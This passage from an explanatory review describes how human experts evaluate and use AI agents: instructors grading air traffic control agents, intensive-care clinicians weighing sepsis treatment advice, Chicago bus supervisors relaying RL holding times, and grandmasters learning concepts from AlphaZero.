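For seven instructors, a W of 0.64 implies a mean ρ of 0.58, so the second published figure adds little support to the first.

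That finding is well supported, though limited in scope. When the researchers shuffled the scores many times to simulate chance, the real agreement was clearly outside the range of the shuffled results. Instructors also graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees, even though they had learned to grade people.

An average correlation of 0.59 is enough to tell good runs from bad ones, but too weak to be a good basis for choosing between two similar agents. Averaging grades from several instructors would help. By the usual formula for averaged ratings, kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), the average grades from two separate panels of seven instructors should correlate at about 0.91. In the examination, however, only one instructor watches each run, so a difference of one grade between two agents may come from differences between the instructors.

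Rank correlations also don't reflect differences in strictness. If one instructor always marked one grade lower than another, their rank correlation would be perfect (ρ = 1), yet the stricter instructor might fail a candidate whom the other would pass. This does not seem to have been a serious problem, because the researchers got similar results with an intraclass correlation, one version of which penalises differences in strictness. But they compared instructors' grades rather than assessors' final verdicts, so it is unclear how often two assessors would disagree about a pass.

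### Two agents that kept aircraft apart and failed

The project first examined two prototypes in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote using interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' comments on the practice exercises. Falcon represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and heights, then uses an evolutionary search to adjust the routes until they are safe and efficient and end in the right place. The developers revised Hawk, and instructors examined it again in August. The table shows which competencies the assessor judged satisfactory.

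| Agent and examination | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon did well on coordination because its search treats the agreed exit conditions as a requirement. Its other grades may understate what the method can do. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic industry body CANSO, NATS researcher Richard Cannon says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with a real-time examination. This contributed to its failure, and Cannon blames a lack of processing power rather than the agent's design. He does not name the agent, but it was probably Falcon, since Hawk only chooses the next clearance.

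The safety grades are the most important result. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Neither agent broke this rule, so both would have scored perfectly on a count of constraint violations. The assessor nevertheless failed Falcon because of "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". The comments on Hawk listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance.

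To ensure separation, a controller has to issue clearances that would keep the aircraft apart even if no further instruction reached them. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the height of another that is crossing its path. An agent might predict that the second aircraft will be gone in time and clear the first to climb all the way. If the prediction is right, they never come close. A trainee learns to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed, so that they stay apart even if a pilot responds late, the wind changes or the radio fails.

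When nothing goes wrong, both methods produce the same outcomes, but an instructor can tell them apart because the fault is visible in the clearance itself. If losses of separation were rare, ninety minutes of simulation would be far too short to reveal the fault through outcomes alone.

Developers can turn part of this standard into a calculation. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) outlines another rules-based agent from the project, Mallard, which tests each plan in a simulator before acting on it. One test assumes that contact with the aircraft is lost for 15 minutes and that they continue on their last clearance. Mallard rejects the plan if they would get too close. Mallard has not yet taken the examination, so it is not known whether instructors would think this test covers everything they mean by ensuring separation.

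### What the written reports changed

Developers can use the report to find out what went wrong when an agent is graded "unsatisfactory". In January, the comments on Hawk's coordination described three aircraft that had left the sector at the wrong height, one so far off that it affected two sectors above. Hawk had not tried to make that aircraft circle as it descended. The developers changed the rules to give more weight to reaching exit heights efficiently. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed height.

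The comments on planning were less concrete. The assessor thought Hawk knew about conflicting traffic and made short-term plans, but did not always consider "the bigger picture". The developers made Hawk look for conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. The August report noted that Hawk positioned aircraft early to make room for later climbs and descents, and described the method as consistent.

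No estimate of the return could have given the developers this information. It is more specific than the preferences that Muslimani and colleagues or Kompatscher and colleagues collected, which show that one behaviour is better than another but not why. But using it requires a person who can interpret the comments and rewrite the rules. Developers can't edit a neural network in this way, so they would have to change a learned agent's reward or training exercises and hope that its behaviour changed as intended.

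Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test. The paper appears to describe a single set of three examination exercises, used in both rounds. If so, the developers revised Hawk after reading detailed reports on its mistakes in those same exercises. Human trainees who resit an examination have the same advantage, but they are less likely to learn a rule that works only in the case that prompted it. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show whether the improvement carries over to other cases.

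### Sound technique and familiar technique

Hawk received better grades than Falcon for controlling. Carvell and colleagues attribute this to the experts who helped write Hawk's rules, which made its technique look natural to instructors. Falcon is more likely to search for a highly optimised path than an orderly, repeatable one, so instructors may mark down a solution that is sound but unfamiliar. Agreement between instructors would not reveal this problem, because they all teach the same technique and could share the same prejudice.

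Familiar technique is still valuable, however, because a controller who has to take over from an agent needs to understand at a glance what it was doing. Kent and colleagues note that optimised paths can look erratic to controllers and are harder to put into the standard phrases that pilots expect. The confusion caused by an unusual route could easily outweigh a small saving in fuel.

Experts also prefer the familiar for reasons beyond these practical needs. Hilburn and colleagues (2022) had 34 controllers work with a machine-learning aid that suggested ways to resolve conflicts, and varied how closely its suggestions were personalised to each controller. The degree of personalisation affected how the controllers responded, including whether they accepted the suggestions. So two controllers with different styles could disagree about the same advice without either being wrong about its safety.

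An agent's unusual method matters more for some competencies than for others. The complaint that separation was not ensured applies to any technique, because it concerns what would happen if an instruction failed to arrive. A low grade for controlling is harder to interpret, because the instructor may have objected to a risk, to extra work for pilots and colleagues, or just to an unusual method. Written reasons let the assessor check which it was, but they don't settle cases where the agent's policy reflects something the expert doesn't know.

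### Letting controllers see what the agent considered

An instructor who sees a strange clearance may not know whether the agent overlooked an aircraft or noticed it and chose badly. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) tried to make the difference visible in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*. They asked controllers to think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon. The display added a list of recent clearances to the usual radar picture and marked the relevant aircraft, meaning the traffic that limits what the agent can safely do with a given flight. For Falcon, it also drew each aircraft's planned route.

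The markings helped controllers diagnose some faults. In one case, Hawk identified the right kind of danger but greatly overestimated it. It treated a pair of aircraft as a conflict because the faster one was behind and catching up. The controllers pointed out that the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that speed, the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes.

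This criticism contrasts with the examination results, in which instructors failed Hawk for taking too little care. Making the agent more cautious would not be enough to satisfy both groups. It has to guard against slow climbs and lost radio contact without overreacting to aircraft that pose no threat. Controllers can more easily tell necessary caution from unnecessary caution when they see which aircraft the agent is reacting to.

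Sometimes the display was not enough for controllers to understand an agent's decisions. For example, they could not understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. They liked seeing Falcon's complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret". Falcon plans for all the aircraft together, and an aircraft can become relevant through its effect on another, so fully explaining one route may involve much of the sector.

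Transparency did not automatically increase trust. When an agent repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft, one controller described growing negativity towards it. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe but still not be trusted if it falls short of controllers' standards. Their findings are preliminary and consist of comments. They did not count how many faults controllers found with and without the markings, so the study gives good examples of what such a display can reveal but does not measure how often it does so.

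### What a learned agent would have to show

Neither Hawk nor Falcon is a learned policy, so the examination results so far show that instructors can grade software, but not how well an agent trained by reward would do. According to Pepper and colleagues, the project has developed five agents, one of which uses RL, but the two rounds of examinations covered only the rules-based and optimisation agents.

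A teaching case, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, describes a hypothetical learned agent that has passed Machine Basic Training and advises a controller in live airspace. It raises the sensible question of whether the test would need to change for such an agent. An instructor can ask a trainee why they did something and get an answer in the terms controllers use. Hawk's developers can at least point to the rule it applied, but the developers of a neural network have no equivalent rule to point to.

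The learned agent is at a much earlier stage. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained policies on simplified tasks with one or two aircraft, with separate training for steering aircraft and for changing their height. An examination exercise requires the agent to do both for a whole sector.

RL agents for air traffic control usually make small adjustments, a habit controllers would find intolerable. An agent might tell a pilot to turn left by 10 degrees three times in a row, where a controller would say "turn left 30 degrees" once. Each instruction takes up the pilot's attention and time on a shared radio frequency. The researchers penalised frequent instructions during training, which led the policy to issue them in short bursts, and a separate program then combined each burst into one clearance.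 A policy with five basic actions steered aircraft about as well as one trained with 37.

The same paper criticises an earlier RL study for penalising only actual losses of separation, which leaves the agent free to learn decisions that would be judged "extremely unsafe" in practice. Instructors failed Hawk and Falcon for this fault, and such a reward would encourage a learned agent to develop it, because a risky clearance receives no penalty if separation is maintained.

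Experts have evaluated learned policies elsewhere in aviation. In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, Cilan, Demir and Yurutken (2026) trained agents to fly manoeuvres as a training tool for future pilots. They evaluated the agents with simulation data and test pilots, and concluded that the agents could match a professional. But a manoeuvre is probably easier to judge than a controller's plan, because it can be compared with a target path and speed, while the plan depends on what might happen to several aircraft at once.

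Even a pass would be a modest qualification. The course is only the first stage of a controller's training, and the version for software omits the radio. The simulator accepts several transmissions at once, so an agent never has to decide which pilot to speak to first. Three runs are also a small sample. An agent that made a serious mistake in one run out of five would still have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of completing all three without one. Instructors assessing a human trainee can also draw on five months of observation.

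Karp and Iannotta reported in *Aerospace America* that NATS planned a 2026 trial in which an agent would receive live information about real flights but send its instructions only to simulated copies of the aircraft. Researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. This is a silent trial in Zhao's sense, and it would test the agent on traffic that no examiner had designed. The comparison becomes less direct once the agent gives a different instruction from the controller, because the simulator has to predict how the real aircraft would have flown. In earlier trials with recorded traffic, controllers commenting on the agent also found mistakes in the simulator, including a sector with the wrong shape.

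## What experts do with an agent's advice

Instructors who grade Hawk don't have to act on its clearances, but a doctor who receives an agent's recommendation still has to treat the patient. The doctor may give the agent's treatment, their own or a mixture of the two, so the agent can help patients only through what doctors do with its advice.

### Four sepsis patients, with and without advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians treat real sepsis cases on screen with advice from the AI Clinician. Fifteen were senior physicians, three doctors in specialist training, and six advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. All worked for one large academic hospital system in the United States.

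The researchers retrained the AI Clinician on the records of 18,143 patients from a newer version of the database it was first trained on. Its estimated return was 83.8, similar to the original's. They then built the AI Clinician Explorer, a display that lets users step through a patient's stay four hours at a time. Line charts show vital signs and laboratory results, with abnormal values in red. One grid shows the agent's action values for the 25 dose pairs, and another shows how often doctors chose each pair in that state. The first grid showed that the agent often valued several treatments almost equally, which a single recommendation would hide.

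Participants used a simpler version that showed each patient's history up to the moment of decision. They treated four patients while thinking aloud. The patients came in random order, but the advice always came in this order:

1. No advice.
2. A sentence giving the recommended treatment.
3. The sentence, plus a chart of the five measurements that did most to place the patient in their state.
4. The sentence, plus a chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the agent's values and coloured by how often doctors had chosen each.

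For both fluids and vasopressors, participants chose whether to start or increase the treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. They rated their confidence and the difficulty of the case on seven-point scales. When they had received advice, they also rated how useful it was and how it affected their confidence.

Nobody knows the right treatment for these patients, so the researchers compared each choice with the agent's recommendation, what the patient's real doctor had done, and what most senior physicians in the study chose without advice. They had picked moments when the agent disagreed with common practice, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary ward.

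Participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with the sentence alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But their confidence in the treatments they chose did not differ significantly between the four conditions. They also rated cases 1.08 points harder with the ranked treatments than with no advice. Sivaraman and colleagues think the explanations made people weigh more factors. Tiredness may also have contributed, since the ranked treatments always came last.

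The explanations had no visible effect on how often participants followed the agent. With advice, participants matched the agent on both fluids and vasopressors about 42% of the time, whichever explanation they saw, compared with 33% without advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only 24 decisions per condition, the study could easily have missed a real increase.

The advice may also have led people to depart from usual practice without following the agent. Agreement with the senior physicians' majority choice fell from 63% without advice to 50% with it, although this difference was not significant either. Of the 36 decisions that departed from the majority choice after advice, only six fully matched the agent's advice.

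### Ignore, negotiate, consider, rely

The recordings of participants thinking aloud showed four patterns that a simple rate of agreement would miss.

Seven participants ignored the advice in all their decisions. One rejected advice to give a vasopressor and a small dose of fluid to a patient whose high blood sugar was probably making her lose a lot of fluid. Advice could still affect participants without changing their decisions. Some felt reassured when the agent agreed with them, and more felt doubt when it disagreed.

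Twelve participants negotiated, accepting some parts of a recommendation and rejecting or postponing others. One followed a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to add some. Another agreed with a small vasopressor dose but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Negotiators were more willing to defer to the recommendation when the patient seemed stable. One accepted a vasopressor in place of fluid because the choice was "a coin toss anyway". Even this group set the advice aside in half of its decisions.

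Three participants considered each recommendation as a whole and either accepted it or made their own decision. One was unsure about a patient with slightly low blood pressure and followed the agent's recommendation, but confidently dismissed the vasopressor dose it recommended for another patient.

Two participants relied on the agent for at least part of every decision. One chose from the ranked treatments by score, assuming that a higher score meant patients had done better. The score was in fact the agent's action value, which can be based on very few patients.

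Negotiators rated the usefulness of the advice at 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.8 for the other participants. Seniority did not seem to explain how participants used the advice, since both of those who relied on the agent were senior physicians, but so were five of the seven who ignored it.

### Where the advice did not fit the work

Clinicians objected to several features of the model, including its dose levels. Its designers had set these by dividing past doses into groups with similar numbers of doses. Patients received little fluid in most four-hour steps, so the third of the five levels was only 75 ml per step. One participant compared this to "sprinkling water on her".

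The four-hour step was also too long for riskier decisions. Doctors would normally give fluid, check the response within an hour or two, and then decide again. Eleven participants wanted to examine the patient before choosing, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The agent can recommend only doses, so it cannot recommend gathering more information first.

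Eight clinicians expected the advice to follow treatment guidelines, with fluids before vasopressors. One lost trust in the agent when it recommended vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was not low. Others compared the advice with their own habits. Two thought it recommended too much fluid, a mistake they also saw their colleagues make.

The chart of measurements showed why the agent had placed a patient in a certain state, but not why it preferred a particular treatment in that state. One participant asked why low blood urea would favour fluids over vasopressors, found no answer, and rejected the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that future displays could show how the patient's condition might develop under different treatments.

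They also suggest designing the advice for negotiation. An agent could compare starting two treatments together with starting one after the other. It could recommend fluids without a vasopressor and leave the exact dose to the doctor, unless the dose is known to matter.

Several participants would not trust the agent without good evidence that it improves outcomes, and some asked for a randomised trial. One doctor instead proposed letting the agent run overnight if it matched that doctor's own decisions 95% of the time. An agent that met this standard could not improve much on the doctor's judgement, though it might let the doctor sleep more.

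### What partly followed advice is worth

The AI Clinician's estimated return assumes that doctors follow its recommendations at every step. If a doctor accepted each recommendation with 90% probability, independently of the others, only 23% of patients (0.9¹⁴) would receive the full recommended sequence over fourteen steps.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model the result as a mixture of the agent's policy and current practice:

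π_effective = θ × π_agent + (1 − θ) × π_current

θ is the adherence level, the probability that the person follows the recommendation. They show that even rare departures can produce results far worse than either policy would achieve alone.

An invented example with two steps shows how. Suppose 85% of patients survive under current practice and 90% survive if doctors follow the agent at both steps. The agent's first step withholds fluid because it plans to give a vasopressor at the next. If the doctor withholds the fluid but then goes back to usual practice, only 40% survive. If the doctor starts with usual practice, 85% survive whatever happens at the second step. The overall survival rate is then:

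90θ² + 40θ(1 − θ) + 85(1 − θ)

If doctors follow half of the agent's recommendations, 75% of patients survive, compared with 85% without the agent. Doctors would have to follow 90% of the recommendations just to match current practice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose choosing recommendations based on how often doctors are expected to follow them. In the example, if doctors are expected to follow less than 90% of the agent's advice, the agent should recommend the usual first step. Solving a standard RL problem gives the best recommendations for a given adherence level, and in the model these never do worse than current practice. That guarantee depends on knowing how patients respond to treatment and how doctors respond to advice.

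The basic formula also assumes that people choose between two complete actions, but negotiators often did not. The participant who added fluid to the recommended vasopressor chose a combination that matched neither the agent's recommendation nor, probably, their own usual practice. An evaluation would need to record the treatment given, not just whether the advice was accepted or rejected.

Overriding advice can also help. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode an algorithm 71% of the time. Profitability fell by 5.77% overall, but overrides improved it for products with growing sales, where the algorithm had less history to learn from.

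### Bus supervisors in Chicago

Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025), in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*, tested RL advice in live use on two Chicago bus routes. When one bus falls behind, more passengers wait for it and slow it further, while the next bus catches up. Supervisors can even out the gaps by holding a bus at a stop.

Uneven gaps lengthen the average wait even if the number of buses stays the same:

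average wait = (H ÷ 2) × (1 + (σ ÷ H)²)

H is the average gap between buses and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Passengers wait 4 minutes on average if buses come exactly every 8 minutes, but 6.25 minutes if the gaps alternate between 2 and 14 minutes.

The agent chose a holding time in steps of 30 seconds. Its state included the gaps to neighbouring buses, the bus's position on the route, and estimates of how many passengers were on board and how many were boarding. The reward counted the waiting and riding time of the passengers affected. During training in a simulator, drivers held for only 50% to 100% of the time the agent chose, so it learned to allow for drivers who only partly followed its advice.

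The researchers limited how long the agent could hold a bus and how late it could make one. The system also offered a simpler recommendation:

holding time = (gap behind − gap ahead) ÷ 2, or zero if this is negative

If the next bus is 12 minutes behind and the previous one left 6 minutes ago, the rule holds the bus for 3 minutes, which makes both gaps 9 minutes. Supervisors can check this rule in their heads and could use it when the agent's advice seemed wrong.

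In both pilots, supervisors read the recommended time on a phone or tablet, told the driver, and confirmed the instruction in the app. The first pilot ran for five days in October 2022 on route 81, where absences were causing 15% to 25% of trips to be cancelled. A supervisor adjusted departures from one terminal. The second ran on weekday afternoons from 6 to 17 November 2023 on route 66, where two supervisors held buses at stops along the way.

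On route 81, drivers followed 28 of 80 instructions (35%), meaning they left within 45 seconds of the time the supervisor gave them. On route 66, they followed 99 of 174 (56.9%), but by a looser test that counted a driver as compliant if the bus stayed unusually long at the stop. About 10% of buses with no instruction would also have passed this test. Both figures describe drivers' responses to supervisors, so they do not show how often supervisors disagreed with the agent.

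Drivers were less likely to comply when an instruction moved them further from the timetable. The transit agency had told them that it would not enforce punctuality during the pilot, but some may have kept to the timetable out of habit or for fear of losing part of their break. Drivers who did not comply also tended to have more years of service. This comparison may be biased, because junior drivers may fall behind more often and so receive more instructions.

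The table compares each pilot with the two weeks before it.

| | Route 81, morning | Route 81, afternoon | Route 66, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before | 7.25 minutes | 8.28 minutes | 5.13 minutes |
| Average wait during pilot | 6.62 minutes | 6.63 minutes | 4.83 minutes |
| Passengers on a crowded bus* before | 56.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| Passengers on a crowded bus* during pilot | 54.0 | 54.9 | 56.7 |
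| Trips per day before | 20.7 | 20.9 | 43.3 |
| Trips per day during pilot | 21.2 | 22.2 | 41.7 |

*The load that 90% of buses did not exceed.

Passengers waited less in all three periods, but the RL agent may not be the only reason. Route 81 received an extra supervisor for the pilot and ran more afternoon trips than before. The previous afternoon supervisor had also been less effective than the morning one. On days with similar numbers of trips, waits were still generally shorter during the pilot, so the extra trips probably do not explain the whole improvement.

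The evidence from route 66 is stronger in one respect. Waits became shorter after the stops where supervisors held buses but not before them, and the improvement lasted for the rest of the route. This is good evidence that holding buses worked, but it does not show that the agent chose better holding times than the simple rule would have, because the pilots did not compare the two.

Unlike in the sepsis example, the benefits appeared despite low compliance, probably because holding one bus can help even if the next driver refuses. Rodriguez and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which following a random 50% of instructions produced 88% of the possible benefit. The benefit fell substantially when the same vehicles never complied. A hospital might likewise need to know whether all its doctors reject some of the advice or a few reject all of it.

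Feedback from supervisors, control-room staff and garage clerks during development shaped the app more than it shaped the agent. Staff said they needed to know how much recovery time a driver had at the end of a trip and when another driver would take over, so the app displayed both. Clerks could enter cancelled trips directly, which updated the recommendations for the buses that followed. During the second pilot, supervisors also used the app to spot very late buses and turned eight of them around before the end of the route, an action the agent could not recommend. Retraining the agent on data from the pilots is left for later work.

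### Advice for control rooms

Power grids, railways and air traffic also depend on operators who have to act quickly and answer for the result. The EU-funded project AI4REALNET is developing AI assistants for all three. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's approach. An assistant could explain its advice, let operators explore alternatives, prompt them to contribute their own ideas, or show them unnoticed patterns in their past decisions.

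GridOptions, a tool already in use in the control room of an electricity transmission operator, presents evidence for and against several options, whereas most tools offer one recommendation to accept or reject. This resembles the ranked treatments in the sepsis study and would suit people who negotiate with the advice. It is meant to reduce both excessive trust and excessive suspicion, but the paper describing it does not measure whether operators' decisions improved.

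*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes how a grid dispatcher would deal with an overloaded power line. The assistant recommends an action and gives its predicted effect and its confidence. The dispatcher can accept the advice, ask for more information, or look for another action with the help of a second agent or a power-flow calculation. A dispatcher who changes half of a recommendation can use that calculation to test the new combination before using it, which is a major advantage over medicine.

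The most direct evidence so far from practitioners in these fields comes from Hilburn and colleagues' experiment, which gave air traffic controllers personalised advice. Such results show whether controllers accept advice, and they may accept familiar advice even when unfamiliar advice is better.

### Chess grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Experts can also be wrong, and an agent that has found a better method may be able to teach it to them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

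They looked for concepts in the numbers inside AlphaZero's neural network. At each move, the program explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones from the same position and searched for a simple pattern *v* that was stronger in the preferred one at every step:

v · z_preferred ≥ v · z_worse

Here *z* is the list of numbers the network produces for a position, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

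They then filtered the patterns in two ways. To check that a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and tested it on new ones. This version improved more than it did when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. To check that a concept was new, they kept only patterns they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

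Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
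| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen several moves later, which would otherwise have lost the game.

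This is encouraging evidence that experts can learn from an agent, but the experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions. The players may have learned only to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already search for such moves. The test also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it measured agreement with the agent. This is a reasonable standard in chess because AlphaZero's strength is beyond dispute. A sepsis agent has no comparable record, and teaching doctors to agree with it could spread its mistakes.

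### Telling a discovery from an error

A doctor who overrides a recommended dose never sees what that dose would have done for the patient, whereas a chess player can play out AlphaZero's plan and see whether it wins. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor learns whether a machine was right only after acting, for example by taking a biopsy. The study found that even a rational doctor can keep overruling a good machine indefinitely under these conditions.

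*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes that the agent learn from clinicians' overrides until they need to override it less often. The paper contrasts this with much of the work on RL for treatment, which treats the agent as the teacher and a clinician's departure from its policy as an error.

Assuming in advance that the agent or the expert is right can make either approach go wrong. Training an agent on every override would remove its discoveries as well as its errors. In the sepsis study, for example, clinicians objected when the agent recommended vasopressors before fluids, but Sivaraman and colleagues note that some evidence favours giving vasopressors early. Training the agent to avoid this might therefore remove something useful.

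A doctor's reason for objecting to the agent's advice helps in judging which of them is right. The doctor is probably right about a patient if the objection is based on information the agent lacks, such as a known tumour or an ultrasound scan. If both have the same information and the doctor objects only because nobody treats patients that way, either could be right.

Researchers can also check how much evidence the agent had. The AI Clinician's most aggressive advice in one state was based on six patients, too few to support a discovery. If a recommendation changes when researchers retrain the agent on another hospital's records or group the patients differently, it was probably noise. A recommendation that stays the same may still be wrong, because the link between treatment and severity of illness can bias every hospital's records in the same way.

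Researchers can also test the advice by checking the agent's short-term predictions. If it predicts that a drug will raise blood pressure within four hours, they can see whether that happened to similar patients who received the drug. A wrong prediction is a good reason to reject the advice, but a correct one does not show that more patients will survive. A panel of specialists could judge the recommendation without knowing that it came from an agent, though they may share the habit that the recommendation goes against.

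These checks are better at exposing errors than at confirming discoveries. To confirm a discovery, researchers would need to compare outcomes in a trial, ideally starting with decisions on which doctors already disagree. The 19 decision regions that Zhang and colleagues found for low blood pressure are good candidates, because doctors had given similar patients different treatments there. Sivaraman and colleagues similarly propose testing recommendations separately for particular kinds of patient. Doctors could then adopt one well-supported recommendation without trusting the whole policy.

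Such a trial should also allow for changes in how people use advice over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice had accounted for such changes. They separate the effect of first receiving advice from the effect of getting used to it. Suppose advice initially saves five more patients in every hundred, but doctors later check it less carefully and the benefit falls to two. A trial of only the first use would overstate the lasting benefit.

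Doctors may also lose skills while they receive advice. To measure this, Wang and Baiocchi would withdraw the advice from some doctors and compare their decisions with those of doctors who never had it. In their proposed trial, some people get advice throughout, some never get it, and the rest start or stop at different times. Participants in the sepsis study received only three recommendations each, and the Chicago pilots lasted one and two weeks, so none of these studies could have measured such longer-term effects.
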